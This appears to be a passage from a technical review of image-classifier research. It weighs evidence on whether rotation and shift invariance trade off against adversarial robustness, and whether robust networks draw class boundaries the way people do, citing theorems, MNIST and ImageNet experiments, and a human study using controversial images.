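Kamath and colleagues also proved a trade-off in an artificial task. Each "picture" has one strong value and a large number d of faint ones. The strong value matches the label, +1 or −1, with probability p. Each faint value varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 around an average of 2/√d or −2/√d, and the label and a fixed pattern together determine the sign. With 10,000 faint values, each average is only 0.02 from zero. A single faint value is almost useless for predicting the label, but all of them together identify it more than 97% of the time.

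A turn moves the faint values round in a cycle and leaves the strong one where it is, much as a quarter turn leaves the central pixel in place. A pixel attack can reverse all the faint values at once, because each leans so little. Write S for a classifier's accuracy on turned pictures and A for its accuracy under attack. The theorem then says that

A ≤ 1 − S·(1 − p)/p

Suppose the classifier gets 97% of rotated pictures right. Its accuracy under attack can then be at most about 35% if the strong value matches the label 60% of the time, and at most about 89% if the strong value matches 90% of the time.

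Kamath and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness cannot both be high, but their formula supports a weaker claim. The conflict is severe when the stable evidence is poor and nearly disappears when it is good. In the second case, a classifier that used only the strong value would be right 90% of the time on both tests. The theorem therefore shows that recognising turned pictures makes a network fragile when the network has to get its accuracy from faint patterns, but not that it does so in general. These faint patterns act here like the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues.

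### A white dot and a black dot

Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, found a conflict between invariance and robustness in an even simpler task that uses shifts instead of rotations. Each class contains a single picture, a white dot on grey in one and a black dot on grey in the other. Grey has the value 0, white +1 and black −1.

A linear classifier that knows where the dot is can look at that one pixel. An attacker then has to erase the dot, which takes an ℓ2 change of about 1. But a linear classifier that must give the same answer wherever the dot lies can use only the total brightness, +1 or −1. The attacker can cancel a total of +1 by darkening every one of the d pixels by 1/d, and the size of that change is

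√(d × 1/d²) = 1/√d

For a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, this is about 0.036. The white dot still looks white, but darkening it any further makes the classifier label it black. Larger pictures are even easier to attack. Singla and colleagues proved that infinitely wide networks of two simple designs behave like these two linear classifiers, and real networks trained on the dots came close to the prediction.

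Their cleanest test on real data used a one-layer convolutional network on MNIST. They changed only the padding, the extra border of pixels around each picture, which controls how much the network's answer depends on position. As the share of pictures that the network labelled the same way after a shift rose from 18% to 98%, the network became less robust to pixel attacks. They found the same pattern across well-known designs. AlexNet, for example, was less stable under shifts than newer convolutional networks but more robust to pixel attacks. This comparison is weaker evidence because the designs differ in many other ways.

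Invariance does not always reduce robustness, though. Singla and colleagues built two further artificial datasets and measured the average ℓ2 change needed to make each network misclassify an input. With 50 random patterns per class, the average was 0.033 for a shift-invariant network and 0.113 for a fully connected one, which has no built-in invariance. With smooth waves instead, the shift-invariant network was more robust, with an average of 0.272 against 0.129 for the fully connected one.

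The likely reason is that a shifted wave is still a mixture of the same sine and cosine, so ignoring shifts gives the network nothing new to separate. The shifted copies of a random pattern, however, spread out in every direction and leave less room between the classes. Singla and colleagues offer this explanation only tentatively, but it agrees with the theorem of Kamath and colleagues on the main point, which is that the effect of invariance on robustness depends on what evidence remains once the network has to ignore position or angle.

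### A reported gain

In *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) report the opposite result. They tested networks with equivariant layers and no adversarial training. A ten-layer network with quarter-turn symmetry in every layer kept 52.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with a budget of 0.03, just below the usual 8/255. An adversarially trained network without the symmetry kept 54.0%. At a budget of 0.05 the gap was wider, with 37.8% for the symmetric network and 42.1% for the adversarially trained one.

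This would be a remarkable result, since networks without adversarial training normally score close to zero at such budgets, but there are several reasons to doubt it. Wang, Uddin and colleagues used only the one-step gradient attack and PGD, which gradient masking can stop. The gains also depended on the details of the design. On ordinary test pictures, the most robust of their partly equivariant networks combined rotation and scale symmetry. On pictures with added noise, blur or fog, the same design averaged 2.95% at a budget of 0.01, below the ordinary network's 7.28%, while the version with rotation symmetry alone averaged 13.59%. Two other ways of combining the same layers gave almost no robustness to PGD at larger budgets.

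The paper's theory is also weaker than it looks. It proves that an equivariant network's gradient has the same length at every built-in angle. This means the network is equally easy to attack at each of those angles, but does not show that it is hard to attack. Kamath and colleagues note, equivalently, that attacks on a perfectly invariant classifier succeed as often on rotated pictures as on upright ones.

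The studies also address different questions. Kamath and colleagues keep the network design fixed and widen the range of rotations in training, while Wang, Uddin and colleagues compare designs. An equivariant network could start out more robust than an ordinary one and still lose robustness as it learns a wider range of rotations, so both could be right about the direction of the effect. The size of the gain needs to be tested with an independent attack before it can be treated as strong evidence.

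Gains in robustness are more believable when the attack resembles the symmetry built into the network. *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) tested three kinds of equivariant network on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The networks were significantly more robust to attacks using small rotations and shifts, but only marginally more robust to local distortions.

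### The opposite error

Both tests penalise a network for reacting to a change it should ignore, but not for ignoring a change that matters. Networks make this second error too. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed that they could alter the part of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image that determines its class without changing the network's internal activations. They partly blamed the usual training loss, which seems plausible because once one cue is enough for a confident right answer, that loss does little to make the network use others.

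Training against pixel attacks can make classifiers more vulnerable to changes that alter an image's true label but not the network's answer. Jacobsen (2019) reports this effect in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, which compares adversarially robust classifiers with undefended ones.

A toy task shows how this can happen. Suppose people call a grey patch "dark" if its brightness is below 0.4 and "light" if it is above. The dataset contains only dark patches at 0.2 and light patches at 0.9. With a perturbation budget of 0.15, a classifier that uses the correct threshold, 0.4, passes every test, because no dark patch can get above 0.35 and no light patch can get below 0.75.

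With the larger budget of 0.3, the attacker can raise a dark patch to 0.45. The correct classifier then labels it "light", as a person would, but the tester still uses the original label, "dark", and records a failure. A classifier with its threshold at 0.55 gets perfect robust accuracy, because it labels everything up to 0.5 "dark" and everything from 0.6 "light". It therefore scores higher than the correct classifier, even though it is wrong about every patch between 0.4 and 0.55.

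Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, demonstrated the same thing with handwritten digits. For example, they turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and robust networks still classified it as a 3. To find such changes automatically, they searched the training set for the most similar picture of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and made the original more like that picture within the budget. They then asked people to label the results, and counted a change as successful if at least about 70% agreed on a new label.

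The program changed people's answer for 37% of the digits with a budget of 0.4 of the full brightness range, which is common for MNIST but far larger than the budgets for photographs. Editing by hand raised this to 88%. Tramèr and colleagues then tried the pictures on a network that was mathematically guaranteed to keep the correct original label for 87% of the MNIST test digits under any change within that budget. The network agreed with people on 60% of the automatic examples and 12% of the handmade ones. Where the guarantee applied, the network kept the original label even when people now saw a different digit, so its answer was wrong.

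Tramèr and colleagues show that finding a measure of distance that avoids this problem is as hard as solving the recognition task itself. Under such a measure, every picture of a 3 would be closer to every other 3 than to any 5, so one could classify any new picture correctly by finding its closest labelled neighbour.

The perturbation budgets for photographs are much smaller, so excessive invariance is less of a worry there for now. But Bartoldson and colleagues' human check of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures showed that it still occurs. On ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using an ℓ2 change of 19, while random noise of the same size left the bird easy to see.

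Higher robust accuracy can therefore come from better recognition or from ignoring changes that matter. To tell which, testers also need pictures in which a small change alters the content.

### Images that divide robust networks

The second prediction is that if adversarial robustness reflected a general ability to recognise what a picture shows, robust networks would place the boundaries between classes roughly where people do. One way to test this is to find images that two networks classify differently and ask people which network is right.

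Tal Golan and colleagues used such "controversial" images in 2020, with digits and CIFAR-10 classes. According to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), people tended to agree with an adversarially trained network over an ordinary one. But when two robust networks disagreed, the images were often unrecognisable, so they were a poor test of where people draw the line between objects.

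Reznik and colleagues, a group that includes Golan, therefore used an image generator trained on ImageNet, whose output usually contains object-like shapes. A search program adjusted the generator's input until one network confidently saw, say, a lion and another confidently saw a race car. In symbols, it minimised

−log f(A | x) − log g(B | x)

where f and g are the two networks' probabilities for their assigned classes A and B, and x is the image. The total is close to zero only if each network is almost certain of its own class.

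Reznik and colleagues used four networks, two convolutional and two transformers, with robust accuracies from 42.2% to 62.3% at the usual ImageNet budget. The networks form six pairs, and with eight classes, including golden retriever, container ship and military plane, there are 56 ways to assign two different classes to a pair. The researchers kept three images for each combination, 1,008 in total. Sixty participants each judged 168 images, so that ten people judged each image. They had no time limit, and for each image they chose between the two classes and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

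| Whose answers the experimenters compared with one participant's | Images | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four networks | Aimed at that network | 48.6–51.3% |
| The majority of the other participants | The same images | 85.0–86.8% |
| Each of the four networks | Aimed at two of the others | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other robust networks, on average | All 1,008 | 67.3% |
| Another participant, on average | All 1,008 | 81.3% |

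The networks did no better on images that people labelled unanimously or with certainty. On images that all ten people labelled the same way, agreement with the four networks ranged from 45.3% to 54.5%. When participants said they were certain, it ranged from 48.0% to 52.6%. On a finer measure that included the confidence of both people and networks, only the two convolutional networks matched people, and only weakly.

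### How much the two comparisons prove

The figures near 50% are less damaging to the networks than they look. On every image, the two targeted networks give opposite answers, and the participant must choose one of those answers. Each choice therefore agrees with exactly one of the two networks, so their agreement with participants must average 50%. The four networks' scores do average 50.0%.

The 50% score also doesn't measure how far the networks are from people. Suppose two networks agreed with people on 99% of the images the generator could produce. The search would look in the remaining 1% for images that one network gets right and the other gets wrong. If each network was wrong equally often on those images, both would still score 50%.

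The construction allowed one network to do well at the others' expense. Reznik and colleagues checked this by simulating participants whose choices followed one of the networks. That network then scored between 85.5% and 87.9% on the images aimed at it. With real participants, none of the four networks stood out, so the experiment shows that none has class boundaries much closer to people's than the others do.

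The comparison with 17 other networks is more informative. These networks played no part in making the images, and Reznik and colleagues excluded any closely related to the four, so nothing forced their scores towards 50%. On average, the networks still agreed with individual participants 14 points less than participants agreed with each other, and the best reached only 73.2%.

But the way the images were chosen still favours people. The search picked images on which robust networks disagree, and the 17 networks are also robust and learned from similar photographs in similar ways. Pairs of them agreed only 67.2% of the time, no more than they agreed with people, which suggests that the images are hard for this whole family of networks. Nobody searched for images on which people disagree, and Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that individual people may also have hidden weaknesses. The 14-point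 gap is good evidence of a real difference on these images, but the gap on ordinary photographs is probably smaller.

Among the 17 networks, those with higher robust accuracy did not tend to agree more closely with people. This counts against the idea that increasing this kind of robustness would make networks see as people do, though with so few networks, only a strong relationship would show up reliably.

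### Partial resemblance to biological vision

Reznik and colleagues summarise other studies that do find that adversarial training brings networks closer to biological vision. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiments, images designed to change the output or internal activity of adversarially trained networks also affected people's judgements. Similar images change the responses of neurons in monkeys' visual areas, and a 2026 study found that robust networks give stronger control over those responses than ordinary networks do.

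These findings are compatible with the results from controversial images. Adversarial training directly controls a network's answers only near real photographs, and many of the generated images lie further away. An image made to influence a network can also influence a person even if the two share only some of the features they rely on. Both might respond to fur and a snout but disagree about a shape that is half lion and half lorry.

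Reznik and colleagues also did not test ordinary networks, so their experiment cannot show whether adversarial training made the networks more or less like people. The 2020 results suggest that it made them more alike. Together, the two sets of results suggest that adversarial training removes some differences between the networks and human vision but not others.

Training models to generate images may do more. Reznik and colleagues point to classifiers that use a text-to-image generator to judge which label best explains a picture. In a 2024 study, these classifiers relied on shape much as people do, came close to human accuracy on unusual images and made similar mistakes. Nobody had yet tested whether their class boundaries on ImageNet-scale images match people's.

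### One ability or several?

Two tests can measure the same ability even if training a network to do better on one makes it do worse on the other. A student with one evening to revise for physics and chemistry will do better in one at the expense of the other, even if the same general aptitude helps with both. A better way to compare the tests is to check whether networks not specially trained for either tend to do well on both or badly on both.

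The available evidence suggests that they often do not. Networks trained on very large image collections have become much better at recognising rotated objects, but large vision-language models from the same period still lost more than half their accuracy on adversarial images made for other models. In the table from Kamath and colleagues, one network scores 84% on rotated images and zero under attack. Differences this large would be surprising if a single ability explained both scores. A more direct check would be to score many independently trained networks on both tests and see whether the scores correlate after controlling for clean accuracy.

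People do well on both tests, at least with enough time and against attacks made for ordinary networks, so one way of seeing may still be enough for both. In the artificial task of Kamath and colleagues, for example, a classifier that relied on the strong value would withstand both the rotation and the attack, because neither affects that value. In a photograph, the nearest equivalent might be the overall structure of an object, if a network could learn to recognise it from any side.
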